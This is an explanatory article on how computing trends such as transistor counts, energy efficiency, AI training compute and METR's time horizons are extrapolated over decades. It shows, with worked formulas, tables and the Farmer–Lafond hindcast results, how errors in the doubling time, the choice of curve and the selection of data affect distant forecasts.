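# Extrapolating computing trends over decades and centuries: sensitivity, revisions and track record

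## What is doubling, and how a trend is carried forward

For decades computers have become faster, cheaper and more energy-efficient at a fairly steady percentage rate. People who forecast computing thirty or a hundred years ahead often start by assuming that this rate will hold. They fit a growth formula to past progress and extend it beyond the last data point. The result can depend heavily on a few of the inputs. One forecast was that in 2048 computers would reach a physical limit on how little energy an operation can use. When the forecast's constants, including the doubling time, were revised, the date moved to about 2080, although the physical law behind the limit was unchanged.

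### Constant percentage growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time, like a bank balance at fixed interest. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double at that rate. If the quantity starts at Q₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it has reached

Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^(t/T)

The starting value Q₀ and the doubling time T determine the whole curve. Both are fitted constants, which means the forecaster picks them to make the formula match past data.

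Setting t to one year gives the yearly growth factor, 2^(1/T). A doubling time of two years gives a factor of the square root of 2, about 1.41, or growth of 41% a year. Growth of 50% a year would multiply a quantity by 2.25 over two years, rather than by 2. A doubling time of six months means two doublings a year, so the yearly factor is 4. The doubling time in years is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of the yearly factor.

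Published trends come in all of these units. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, gives the growth of the computation used to train leading language models in three equivalent ways: 5x a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, and 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. The familiar shortcut for doubling time, dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate, works for bank interest but badly for these faster trends. Epoch's figure for AI chip performance per dollar is 49% growth a year, for which the shortcut gives a doubling time of 1.4 years and the exact formula gives 1.7.

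On an ordinary graph, exponential growth looks like a long flat stretch and then a wall. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic chart, where equal distances up the vertical axis stand for equal ratios, so that the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the formula above shows what happens to the curve:

log Q(t) = log Q₀ + t × (log 2)/T

A straight line on a logarithmic chart means a constant growth rate, as Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) explains. The line's slope depends only on the doubling time, and a shorter doubling time makes it steeper. Carrying the trend forward means extending the line.

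In practice, researchers usually fit the line by regression. In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) collected the speed and measured power draw of machines from ENIAC, an electronic computer announced in 1946, to the PCs and servers of 2009. They found that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled every 1.57 years. In a talk on the same work, *Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time*, Koomey (2010) gave an R² of 0.983, where 1 would put every point on the line. The fit is this tight partly because the data cover such a long rise. Sixty-three years at 1.57 years per doubling is about 40 doublings, or roughly a trillionfold increase, which is far larger than the two- or threefold gap between the best and worst machines of a single recent year.

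### The quantities that people call "Moore's law"

Strictly speaking, Moore's law concerns only the number of components on a chip, which Intel co-founder Gordon Moore wrote about in 1965 and 1975. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) observed that the name had come to cover almost anything in the semiconductor business that makes a straight line on semi-log paper. The popular version, that computing performance doubles every 18 months, fits the record of personal computers quite well, but Koomey and colleagues point out that Moore never said it.

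At least six different quantities go by the name, or get forecast as if they did.

The number of components per chip has the longest steady record. The average processor had 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, a doubling every 2.03 years according to Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts*. Moore traced the early growth to larger chips, finer features and what he called "cleverness", meaning circuit designs that wasted less of the chip's area. Cleverness stopped contributing once there was no wasted area left. Engineers also used Moore's law as a benchmark for their own pace of work, which made it partly self-fulfilling.

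Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor steps through each second. Smaller transistors switch faster, so clock speeds rose for a long time. But switching produces heat, and a chip can shed only a limited amount, which limits clock speed. Designers responded by putting several processing cores on one chip, and *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes core counts going from one to 16, 32 or more. On such a chip, the transistor count can keep doubling while the clock speed stays the same, though software benefits from the extra cores only if programmers write it to run in parallel.

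Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a fixed amount of inflation-adjusted money buys. It depends on manufacturing cost, chip design, what sellers charge and which products buyers choose. It can improve unevenly. Epoch AI reports that the price-performance of AI chips has improved by an average of 49% a year since 2023, but it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips became the majority of new spending.

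Energy efficiency is the number of operations a computer performs per unit of energy. In the vacuum tube era, it improved because designers made tubes smaller and ran them at lower currents, partly to keep them from failing in the heat. Later, it improved mainly because transistors shrank, and a smaller transistor needs less power to switch.

The speed of the world's largest supercomputer depends on everything above and on how big a machine somebody is willing to pay for. Koomey found in *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time* that this speed doubled every year from 2002 to 2009, but only every 2.3 years over the next decade.

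Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one AI model. It is a total over the whole training run, which may last months, whereas clock speed and supercomputer speed are rates per second. A developer can raise it by buying more chips or running them for longer, even if the chips themselves don't improve.

| Quantity and period | Doubling time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
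| Transistors per processor, 1971–2021 (Our World in Data) | 2.03 years | 1.41 |
| Performance of personal computers, 1975–2009 (Koomey and colleagues) | 1.5 years | 1.59 |
| Energy efficiency, all computers, 1946–2009 (Koomey and colleagues) | 1.57 years | 1.56 |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 1.7 years | 1.49 |
| Fastest supercomputer, decade after 2009 (Koomey) | 2.3 years | 1.35 |
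| Training compute, leading language models, since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 5.2 months | 5 |

The yearly factors in the table are conversions by the formula above, apart from Epoch's two.

Most of these doubling times are similar, which probably explains why they came to share a name. While shrinking components drove all of these trends, the quantities improved together. Moore called this an exception to Murphy's Law, because making things smaller improved speed, power consumption, reliability and cost at the same time. Confusing transistor counts with PC performance was therefore a fairly small mistake in 1990. The mistake is larger when shrinkage stops improving one of the quantities, as happened with clock speed, or when a quantity has an additional cause that the others lack.

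Money is an additional cause of growth, most clearly in training compute. Epoch AI split the growth in training compute since 2018 into faster chips (1.41x a year), more chips per training run (1.69x) and longer runs (1.53x). Because growth factors multiply, their shares of the total are fairly compared using logarithms. By that measure, about 40% of the growth came from more chips, a third from longer runs and a little over a quarter from faster chips. (The three factors multiply to about 3.6x, somewhat below the 4.2x that Epoch measured directly, because data on some models are missing.) Nearly three-quarters of the growth therefore came from developers paying to use more hardware for longer.

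*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gets at the same thing by division. If training compute grows 5x a year and a dollar buys 1.4x as much computing each year, investment must grow by 5/1.4, or about 3.57x a year. That is very close to Epoch AI's estimate that training costs grow 3.5x a year. Growth rates for individual companies are in the same range. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists compute spending as growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. It puts Anthropic's spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

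"Spending" needs the same care as "Moore's law", though. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9x a year from 2019 to 2025, while an earlier estimate put growth in total training costs at 2.4x a year. It attributes the difference to training runs getting longer, so that each used up more of a machine's life, and to staff costs, which count towards training a model but not towards building a supercomputer.

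A doubling time measured for one quantity can therefore be badly wrong for another. Epoch AI reports that the training compute of the top language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Doubling every two years, as transistor counts have, would have produced only about a tenfold rise.

### Four choices in every projection

Before extending a trend, a forecaster has to decide what to measure, which years to fit, what shape of curve to use and whether the curve has an upper limit. Published forecasts don't always state all four decisions.

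A single name in the table can cover several measurements, which can follow different trends. The 1.57-year figure for energy efficiency describes computers at full load, but business servers typically run at full load only 5 to 15% of the time, and desktops and laptops less. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* (2016), Koomey and Sam Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD found that efficiency in typical use, which includes long idle periods, improved faster between 2008 and 2016 than efficiency at full load. Koomey also warned in the 2010 talk that performance on real software, performance on benchmarks and transistor counts all follow different trends.

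The span of data can matter as much. Koomey originally fitted one line to the whole period from 1946 and did not look closely at the years after 2000. When he went back to the same data, he found that efficiency at full load had been doubling only every 2.6 years since 2000. The original fit still had an R² of 0.983, because nine slower years at the end of a 63-year climb barely affect it. Yet those nine years arguably matter most for a forecast. With a short span, a single year can change the trend substantially. In Epoch AI's breakdown of training compute, chip speed grows about 1.4x a year if the data start in 2018 and 1.6x if they start in 2017, which changes the doubling time from about two years to about one and a half.

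A forecast also depends on the shape of the curve. The default is a plain exponential, which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Some forecasters prefer a double exponential, where the growth rate rises exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking and the line bends upward. Others expect an S-curve, which starts out like an exponential and levels off below a ceiling. These shapes are often hard to distinguish using past data. In the standard S-curve, the logistic, a quantity that has reached 10% of its ceiling is only 10% below the exponential it started on. At half the ceiling, it is lower by a factor of two, which is about the size of the scatter Koomey and colleagues found among machines from a single year. So a trend could fall most of a doubling behind the exponential before the bend was obvious on a noisy chart.

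The ceiling may be physical. Landauer's principle, a result in thermodynamics, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which limits the efficiency of any computer that erases bits. *Sustainable Computing* (2022) notes that nobody yet knows how close CMOS circuits, the standard technology of today's chips, can come to this limit in practice. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes reversible computing, in which a machine can always reconstruct its inputs from its outputs, as having no known fundamental limit of this kind. A forecast that uses Landauer's limit as its ceiling therefore assumes that future computers will still erase bits.

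Other limits are economic, and they can be reached sooner. Moore illustrated one by extrapolating the chip industry's sales as a share of world output. The share was about 0.1% in 1986. On the same trend, it would reach 1% by about 2005, 10% by about 2025 and 100% by the middle of the century. He used this to show that the growth had to slow. The share was doubling only about every six years, which is slow by computing standards. A quantity growing 3 or 4x a year, such as AI spending, could reach the same limit much sooner.

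A limit can also apply to only one of the factors behind a trend. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but runs can't keep getting longer forever. Epoch AI thinks that overall growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

### Level forecasts and date forecasts

With the four choices made, a forecaster can read the line in two directions. A level forecast fixes the date and asks how large the quantity will be. If it doubles every two years, then in ten years it will be 2⁵, or 32, times its present size. A date forecast fixes a target size Q* and asks when the quantity will get there:

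t = T × log₂(Q*/Q₀)

A thousandfold rise takes almost exactly ten doublings, which is about twenty years if each doubling takes two years and a little over four years if each takes 5.2 months.

Level forecasts and date forecasts come from the same line, but the same mistake affects them differently. If the starting value is ten times too high and everything else is right, every level forecast will be ten times too high, at any horizon. Every date forecast will be too early by however long a tenfold rise takes, which is 3.3 doublings, so a large error in level can mean a small error in date if the trend is fast. The date error is 6.6 years for a quantity that doubles every two years and 17 months for one that doubles every 5.2 months.

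Date forecasts have an extra weakness because someone has to supply the target, which can be the least certain number in the calculation. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* estimated that computing would reach Landauer's limit in 15 to 60 years. To get a figure near the short end, under 18 years, it assumed that every transistor on a chip discards a bit, which it called the pessimistic extreme. If fewer transistors do, the limit is further off and the date is later, even though the trend is unchanged. And if a ceiling lies below the target, a forecast of the level in a given year may only be too high, but a date forecast gives a year for something that will never happen.

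## How a small change in the doubling time changes a distant forecast

An error in the doubling time distorts a long-range forecast far more than an error in the starting value, because its effect compounds over time.

### Levels

The doubling time T is in the exponent of the formula for a level forecast, Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^(t/T), so the effect of changing it is easiest to see in logarithms. The number of doublings is n = t/T, and each doubling adds about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, to the natural logarithm of the level.

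Now lengthen the doubling time by a small fraction e, where e = 0.1 means 10%. The same stretch of years has room for only n/(1 + e) doublings, roughly n × e fewer than before. The logarithm of the level falls by about

0.69 × n × e

Over ten doublings, a 1% error in the doubling time changes the natural logarithm of the level by about 0.069, and the level by about 7%. This shortcut multiplies the number of doublings by the fractional error and by ln 2. For larger errors it exaggerates the change in the logarithm. The level changes by a factor of exactly 2^(n × e/(1 + e)), where n is the number of doublings and e is the fractional error.

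If a forecaster revises a doubling time from 2 years to 2.2, the number of doublings in 10 years drops from 5 to about 4.5, and the 10-year forecast falls by a factor of only 1.4. The same revision lowers the 50-year forecast by a factor of about 5, the 100-year forecast by a factor of 23, and the 300-year forecast by a factor of about 13,000.

Actual estimates of doubling times often differ by more than 10%. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked at how much computing a dollar has bought since the 1940s. The amount grew tenfold roughly every 5 years when measured in instructions per second, and every 7.7 years when measured in floating-point operations per second (arithmetic on decimal numbers). Those rates convert to doubling times of 1.5 and 2.3 years, and neither measure is obviously wrong. The table covers about that range.

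| Doubling time | Growth after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 102 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 2 years | 32 | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 2.5 years | 16 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 1.1 × 10¹² |

The fastest and slowest rows differ by a factor of six after ten years and by a factor of 100 million after a hundred.

A close fit to past data does not guarantee an accurate distant forecast. In *Trying to fit exponential data*, Cook (2025) warns that when a regression line is extended beyond the data, a small error in its slope produces a gap between the forecast and the true trend that widens every year. Converting back from logarithms turns this gap into a multiplying factor. Random year-to-year errors also accumulate as the horizon lengthens.

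### Dates

Solving the same formula for the time needed to reach a target Q* gives t = T × log₂(Q*/Q₀), which is proportional to the doubling time T. A millionfold rise needs about 20 doublings, so it takes 40 years if each takes 2 years and 44 years if each takes 2.2. The target affects the date only through its logarithm, so a tenfold error in either the target or the starting value shifts the date by 3.3 doubling times.

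Date forecasts can therefore look robust even when the measurements behind them are poor. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, relies on this. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. It found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and it extrapolated the trend to tasks that take a human a month. METR noted that if all its measurements were off by a factor of ten, the forecast date would move by only about two years. This matches the formula, since a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each.

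When METR fitted the trend to its 2024 and 2025 data alone, the forecast date moved about 2.5 years earlier. This was a larger shift than a tenfold measurement error would have caused. The technical paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports an 80% interval of only about two years, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, based on 10,000 random perturbations of the data. That interval does not account for future changes in the trend or for whether the test tasks resemble real work. The researchers say that most of their uncertainty comes from these omissions.

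Forecast dates seem sturdier than forecast levels partly because their errors are measured in different units. Under the earlier revision of the doubling time from 2 years to 2.2, the original forecast for year 100 is too high by a factor of 23, and the quantity reaches the forecast level in year 110 instead. These are the same error, because ten years at 2.2 years per doubling is about 4.5 doublings, or a factor of 23. The date may be enough for someone who only wants to know roughly when a threshold will be reached, but someone planning for a particular year needs the level, which can be far off even when the date looks stable.

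Forecast dates also become uncertain when the growth rate is poorly known. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* forecast when the most expensive training run would cost more than $233 billion in real terms. It started from a cost of $380 million in 2025 and assumed growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, a doubling every year and a half. The forecast was 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062.

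Varying the starting cost alone across Epoch's range of $55 million to $1.5 billion, a 27-fold spread, moves the date only between about 2036 and 2043. Varying the growth rate alone, from 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, moves it between about 2034 and 2053. These dates extend further on the late side because the waiting time is inversely proportional to the growth rate. Halving the rate adds 14 years, while raising it by half takes off fewer than five.

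Epoch AI more recently estimated that training costs grow 3.5x a year, or 0.54 orders of magnitude. Using that rate in the same calculation gives a date of about 2030, before the original interval begins. The interval's reliability depended on the range of growth rates used to calculate it.

### Exponential, double exponential or S-curve

The calculations so far assume that the trend is exponential and that only its constants are uncertain, but the choice of curve can affect a forecast more than the constants do.

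Take an invented quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every two years. By year 20 it has reached 1,024. A logistic curve can start from the same value at nearly the same growth rate:

Q(t) = K / (1 + (K/Q₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/T))

The table compares the exponential with two logistic curves, where K is the ceiling, and a double exponential. The double exponential starts with a doubling time of 2.2 years, and its growth rate rises by 1% a year, so that it too passes through 1,024 in year 20.

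| Curve | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 40 | Year 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double exponential | 27 | 1,024 | 4.9 million | 150 billion |
| Exponential | 32 | 1,024 | 1.0 million | 1.1 billion |
| Logistic, ceiling of 1 million | 32 | 1,023 | 512,000 | 999,000 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 100,000 | 32 | 1,014 | 91,300 | 100,000 |

For twenty years the logistic curves stay within about 1% of the exponential, and the double exponential stays within about 16%. With the usual scatter among machines, someone looking at the chart in year 20 would struggle to tell which of the four curves the data followed. By year 60 the highest curve is 1.5 million times the lowest.

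Data from the early part of an S-curve contain very little information about its ceiling. Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, calls it hopeless to infer the final value from data that stop too early. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, cites the view that no estimate of the ceiling deserves trust until the curve has passed its midpoint. It also warns that fitting programs tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as the procedure allows, and recommends choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. Fitting an S-curve can therefore make a forecast too pessimistic, and the forecaster may mistake this pessimism for caution.

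METR fitted an exponential to its time-horizon data and reported that if the data did follow an S-curve, its inflection point (where growth starts to slow) was far in the future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

The two teams probably got such different answers from the same measurements in large part because they scored errors differently. METR fitted its exponential by minimising errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts equally for early and recent models. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so the early models, with their tiny horizons, barely count, and a handful of models from 2024 and 2025 determine the curve's shape. Their S-curve has a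 mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison isn't direct because the two fits optimised different things. They also say that the data alone cannot rule out either shape.

The Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reports that the next model released after their analysis fell off the S-curve, with progress continuing instead of levelling out. One model doesn't settle the long-run question, but the result fits the survey's warning about ceiling estimates that come out too low.

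Ge and colleagues also offer a reason why a long exponential record might end abruptly. They suppose that overall capability is the product of several technologies, each following its own S-curve, with the midpoints spread out in time. They prove that this product keeps growing roughly exponentially, at a gradually falling rate, until the last curve passes its midpoint, and then levels off. On this account, continued growth depends on somebody producing a new technology before the current ones level off. The past trend is evidence that people have done this repeatedly, but it doesn't guarantee that they will do so again.

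*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 forum post, starts from a similar picture but reaches a much more optimistic forecast. It agrees that each kind of hardware follows an S-curve but argues that the overall trend since 1900 bends upwards, as in the double exponential popularised by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It puts the doubling time of price-performance at 0.93 years and falling. Extending that trend to 2030 gives an improvement of roughly 1,000x, compared with about 10x for a plain exponential. The post stresses that these figures are rough and that the curve was fitted by eye.

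More recent figures seem to count against the upward bend. A former chip designer replied to the post that a hundredfold improvement in performance per dollar took 6 years up to 2003, then 9 years up to 2012, then 11 years up to 2023. Those intervals correspond to lengthening doubling times of 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years. Epoch AI's figure for AI chips from 2023 to 2025 is also 1.7 years, although it rests on only twelve quarters of data and weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. A new kind of hardware could still speed the trend up again, but a forecaster who uses the double exponential is assuming an acceleration that these figures do not show.

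### How the data bias the doubling time

Even with the right curve, the doubling time depends on which years and which machines go into the fit.

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reports growth rates from the economist William Nordhaus's history of computing performance. Performance improved by 55% a year on average from 1940 to 2001, but by less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and by around 80% a year after 1980. A trend fitted only to the 1960s and 1970s would have a doubling time of at least 2.6 years, compared with about 1.2 years for one fitted only to the period after 1980. Extrapolated over 50 years, the slower trend gives at most a 500,000-fold improvement, while the faster one gives about a 6-trillion-fold improvement.

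AI measurements show a similar effect over much shorter periods. In its update of the time-horizon data, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days over the full series from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. A thousandfold rise would take 5.4 years at the slowest of these rates and 2.4 years at the fastest.

Recent data are probably a better guide to the future than data from 1950, but a doubling time estimated from a short period is more sensitive to unusual machines. For example, an estimate might use just two machines, one at each end of the period, the first of which was twice as good as was typical for its year. If the true trend over the period is 40 doublings, the estimate will be 39, and the doubling time will be wrong by under 3%. If the true trend is 5 doublings in ten years, the estimate will be 4, and the doubling time will come out as 2.5 years instead of 2.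 Regression over many machines reduces the problem, but an unusual machine near either end of the period still affects the slope more than one in the middle.

Grace (2017) ran into the problem of noisy data when she examined for AI Impacts whether the price of computing was still falling at its earlier rate. She observed that in a trend spanning ten or fifteen orders of magnitude, it hardly matters if each point is accurate only to within three. Over the few years she was studying, the noise could have hidden half an order of magnitude of progress. METR has the same difficulty with its faster 2024–2025 trend. Its 2025 paper expresses low confidence in that fit because it included only seven frontier models.

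Many forecasters fit their trends to record-setting machines, which makes sense for predicting how powerful the best machine will be. But records can rise faster than the underlying technology because the number of attempts grows. Suppose that machines in any given year scatter normally around the typical one, with a standard deviation of one doubling (a factor of two), and that the number of new machines grows from 10 a year to 1,000 a year over two decades. The best of 10 is on average about 1.5 doublings above typical, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. If the typical machine improves by ten doublings over the period, the record improves by 11.7. The fitted doubling time is then 1.7 years instead of 2, and using it to forecast the typical machine a century ahead gives a result that is too high by a factor of more than 300. Fitting separate trends to the best machines and to all machines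 is a partial remedy. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) does this for each year's top performers and for all of the company's datacentre chips.

Epoch AI found a wide range of growth rates when it grouped the same database of AI training runs, up to May 2024, in different ways:

| Models in the fit | Period | Growth in training compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1x |
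| Ten largest at time of release | 2010–2024 | 5.3x |
| Ten largest, after the slowdown | 2018–2024 | 4.2x |
| Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5x |
| OpenAI's flagship GPT models only | five models | 10.9x |

The 9.5x figure for language models is high because they started small and developers were catching up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. They caught up around 2020, and the largest language models then grew about 5x a year. Someone who had extended the 9.5x trend would have mistaken a temporary period of faster growth for a permanent rate. The GPT figure is almost useless as a guide because its 90% interval runs from 4x to 63x.

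By contrast, the exact number of top models made little difference. Epoch tried every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 and got between 5.15x and 5.44x a year. The definition of a frontier model mattered more. Epoch's 2022 definition gave 3.7x a year on the same data.

A forecaster in June 2020 would have had to choose between growth of 3.2x a year for all notable models since 2010 and 6.9x for frontier models. Extrapolated from GPT-3, the largest model of the day, the slower rate gives a largest model of about 8 × 10²⁴ operations by March 2023, and the faster rate gives about 7 × 10²⁵. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, is 2 × 10²⁵, between the two. The forecasts differ by a factor of about nine after less than three years, and by a factor of about 2,000 after ten.

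If the growth rate changes partway through the data, a single line fitted to all of it averages the old and new rates, and a forecast from that line uses a rate that may no longer apply. Epoch found strong evidence that growth slowed among frontier models around 2018. Extending the single-line rate of 5.3x a year for ten years gives a forecast ten times higher than extending the post-2018 rate of 4.2x. The post-2018 rate also depends on whether the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two unusual Go-playing systems that used most of their training compute to simulate games. Epoch left them out. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards, and lowers the recent rate to 3.3x.

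AI Impacts found a larger slowdown in the decline of hardware prices. The cheapest hardware had recently been improving tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with every 4 years over the preceding quarter-century. A thousandfold improvement would take 12 years at the older rate and 30 to 48 years at the newer one.

Forecasters can also see a change in a trend where there is none. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the *World Energy Outlook*, an annual energy forecast that repeatedly predicted that solar installations were about to level off, but they kept growing at the same rate. A few slow years may be the start of a new trend or just random variation, and a forecaster usually has to choose a doubling time before there are enough data to tell which.

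## What tests on past data show about forecast error

Researchers can test long-range forecasting methods on old data instead of waiting decades for the outcome. In a hindcast, a researcher hides everything after some past date, forecasts from the rest, and compares the forecast with what happened. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the unit costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, computer memory, solar panels, industrial chemicals and milk. To get realistic error bars, they derived a formula for how large the error should be at each horizon and checked it against thousands of hindcasts.

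### Shocks that last

Farmer and Lafond work with y, the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. If the cost falls at a steady percentage rate, y follows a straight line over time, and the slope of that line, μ, is called the drift. Real costs never follow the line exactly, so a forecaster has to make an assumption about the deviations.

A forecaster who fits the line by ordinary regression assumes that

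yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ

where eₜ is noise that belongs to year t alone. Suppose a factory fire makes memory chips expensive one year. On this assumption the cost is above the line that year, and the best guess for the next year is back on the line.

Farmer and Lafond instead treat Moore's law as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Each year's cost starts from the previous year's cost, wherever that was, and then moves by the drift plus a new shock nₜ. Applying this year after year from the start gives

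yₜ = y₀ + μt + n₁ + n₂ + … + nₜ

Every past shock stays in the sum, so a bad year raises the cost in all later years unless later good luck cancels it. This is a reasonable description of a new manufacturing process that cuts costs by an extra 20%, since manufacturers are unlikely to forget how to use it, but a poor description of a factory fire.

If the trend line were known exactly, the cost a century from now would differ from it by only one year's noise under the regression model, but by a hundred years of accumulated shocks under the random walk.

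If costs follow a random walk, regression also makes the slope look much more certain than it is. A random walk wanders away from its trend for years at a time, so neighbouring data points tend to miss the line in the same direction, but the usual regression formula treats these misses as independent. Farmer and Lafond's transistor data cover 38 years, with yearly shocks that have an estimated standard deviation of 0.24. For a random walk with those values, a standard regression would typically report a standard error of about 0.006 a year for the slope. The slope would actually vary from one such history to another with a standard deviation of about 0.043, seven times as much.

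A trend can fit past data closely and still forecast poorly. With drift as fast as the transistor's, a trend line fitted to this random walk would typically have an R² above 0.99, higher than the 0.983 that Koomey reported for energy efficiency.

Farmer and Lafond cite earlier studies that found that error bands based on how well a model fits its own data are too narrow. They admit that most of their series are too short for the standard statistical tests to tell the two kinds of process apart. They favor the random walk mainly because it forecasts better, especially over short horizons.

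### How the error grows with the horizon

The forecast for τ years ahead starts from today's value and adds τ steps of the estimated drift, μ̂. The true value will be today's value, plus τ steps of the true drift, plus all the shocks that arrive in between. Subtracting one from the other gives

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (sum of the next τ shocks)

Let K be the standard deviation of a single year's shock. The variances of independent shocks add, so the sum of τ future shocks has variance τK². Because some shocks cancel others, the typical size of this sum grows only with the square root of τ.

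The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes in y. An average of m independent changes has variance K²/m. Any error in this estimate recurs in every future year, so over τ years the error is multiplied by τ and its variance by τ². Uncertainty about the drift therefore adds K²τ²/m to the variance of the forecast error.

Past shocks caused the mistake in the drift, and they are independent of future ones, so the two contributions add:

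variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Future shocks and error in the estimated drift contribute equally to the forecast variance when the horizon is as long as the record, τ = m. Future shocks contribute more at shorter horizons, and drift error contributes more at longer ones. With a record of 37 yearly changes, drift error accounts for 21% of the variance at 10 years and 73% at 100 years. A longer record reduces drift error's share of the variance but does not remove the error from future shocks.

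The forecaster also has to estimate K, which matters when the record is short. If errors are measured in units of the estimated K, their average square is (m − 1)/(m − 3) times the value the formula gives, where m is the number of yearly changes in the record. This factor is 2 when m is 5 and only 1.06 when m is 37.

Farmer and Lafond found that shocks are not quite independent. An unusually good year tends to precede another good one, a pattern called positive autocorrelation. They allow for it by letting a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the following year's change. The variance becomes

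K² × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

Setting θ to zero gives the simpler formula. The preferred value, θ = 0.63, nearly doubles the variance for a long record, because successive shocks tend to go in the same direction and so cancel less often.

### A worked example with transistors

For transistors, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24 from 38 years of data, which give 37 yearly changes. This drift means that cost falls by 39% a year and halves every 1.4 years. The table uses their formulas and, as in their solar panel forecast, a 95% range of two standard deviations either side of the central forecast. The margin is the factor by which the cost could turn out higher or lower than the central forecast.

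| Years ahead | Central forecast: cost falls by a factor of | Margin, independent shocks | Margin, θ = 0.63 | 95% range for the fall, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 148 | 5.5 | 10 | 15 to 1,500 |
| 30 | 3.3 million | 34 | 125 | 26,000 to 410 million |
| 100 | 5 × 10²¹ | 10,000 | 310,000 | 2 × 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10²⁷ |

Only the 10-year row lies within the 20-year limit of Farmer and Lafond's main test. The other two rows extrapolate the error formula beyond that limit, and no test covers the last one.

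If such costs follow a random walk, an ordinary regression on them would typically give margins of 2.4, 2.6 and 4.9 at the three horizons. The regression's margin for a century ahead would be smaller than the random walk's margin for ten years ahead.

With independent shocks, 37 yearly changes put the halving time between about 1.2 and 1.6 years. Over a century, this small uncertainty in the drift accounts for most of the margin. Even if the drift were known exactly, future shocks would still leave a margin of about 740 with θ at 0.63.

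The same forecast looks less alarming when expressed as a date, because the central trend enters the range forecast for year 100 at about year 75 and leaves it at about year 125.

Transistors are also one of the steadier computing series. The yearly shocks to the cost of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, have a standard deviation of 0.38. The 10-year margin for DRAM is therefore a factor of about 39, so its cost could fall by between 2.3-fold and 3,500-fold in a decade. Across all the technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that those that improve faster have larger shocks, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. They know of no prior reason to expect this, but suggest that investors in technology may be trading risk against return, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations.

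### What the hindcasts found

In their main test, Farmer and Lafond based each forecast on only the five most recent yearly changes. That is very little history, but it let them make many forecasts from short series. They made 6,391 forecasts, with horizons of up to 20 years.

Forecast errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but with independent shocks the formula gives squared errors about half as large as the real ones. Setting θ to 0.63 corrected the predicted size at nearly every horizon from 1 to 20 years, and the errors then also followed the predicted distribution.

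The fix is less impressive than it sounds because Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to match the errors. When they estimated θ from the individual series and averaged the results, they got only 0.25, which was statistically inconsistent with the observed spread of errors. The estimate for transistors alone is 0.19. Series this short give poor estimates of θ, so 0.63 might still be about right. It might also reflect something else that makes errors larger, such as a drift that changes over time. Farmer and Lafond leave open whether their model is correctly specified. Still, they adjusted only one number to match the errors at twenty horizons, and the match could easily have failed.

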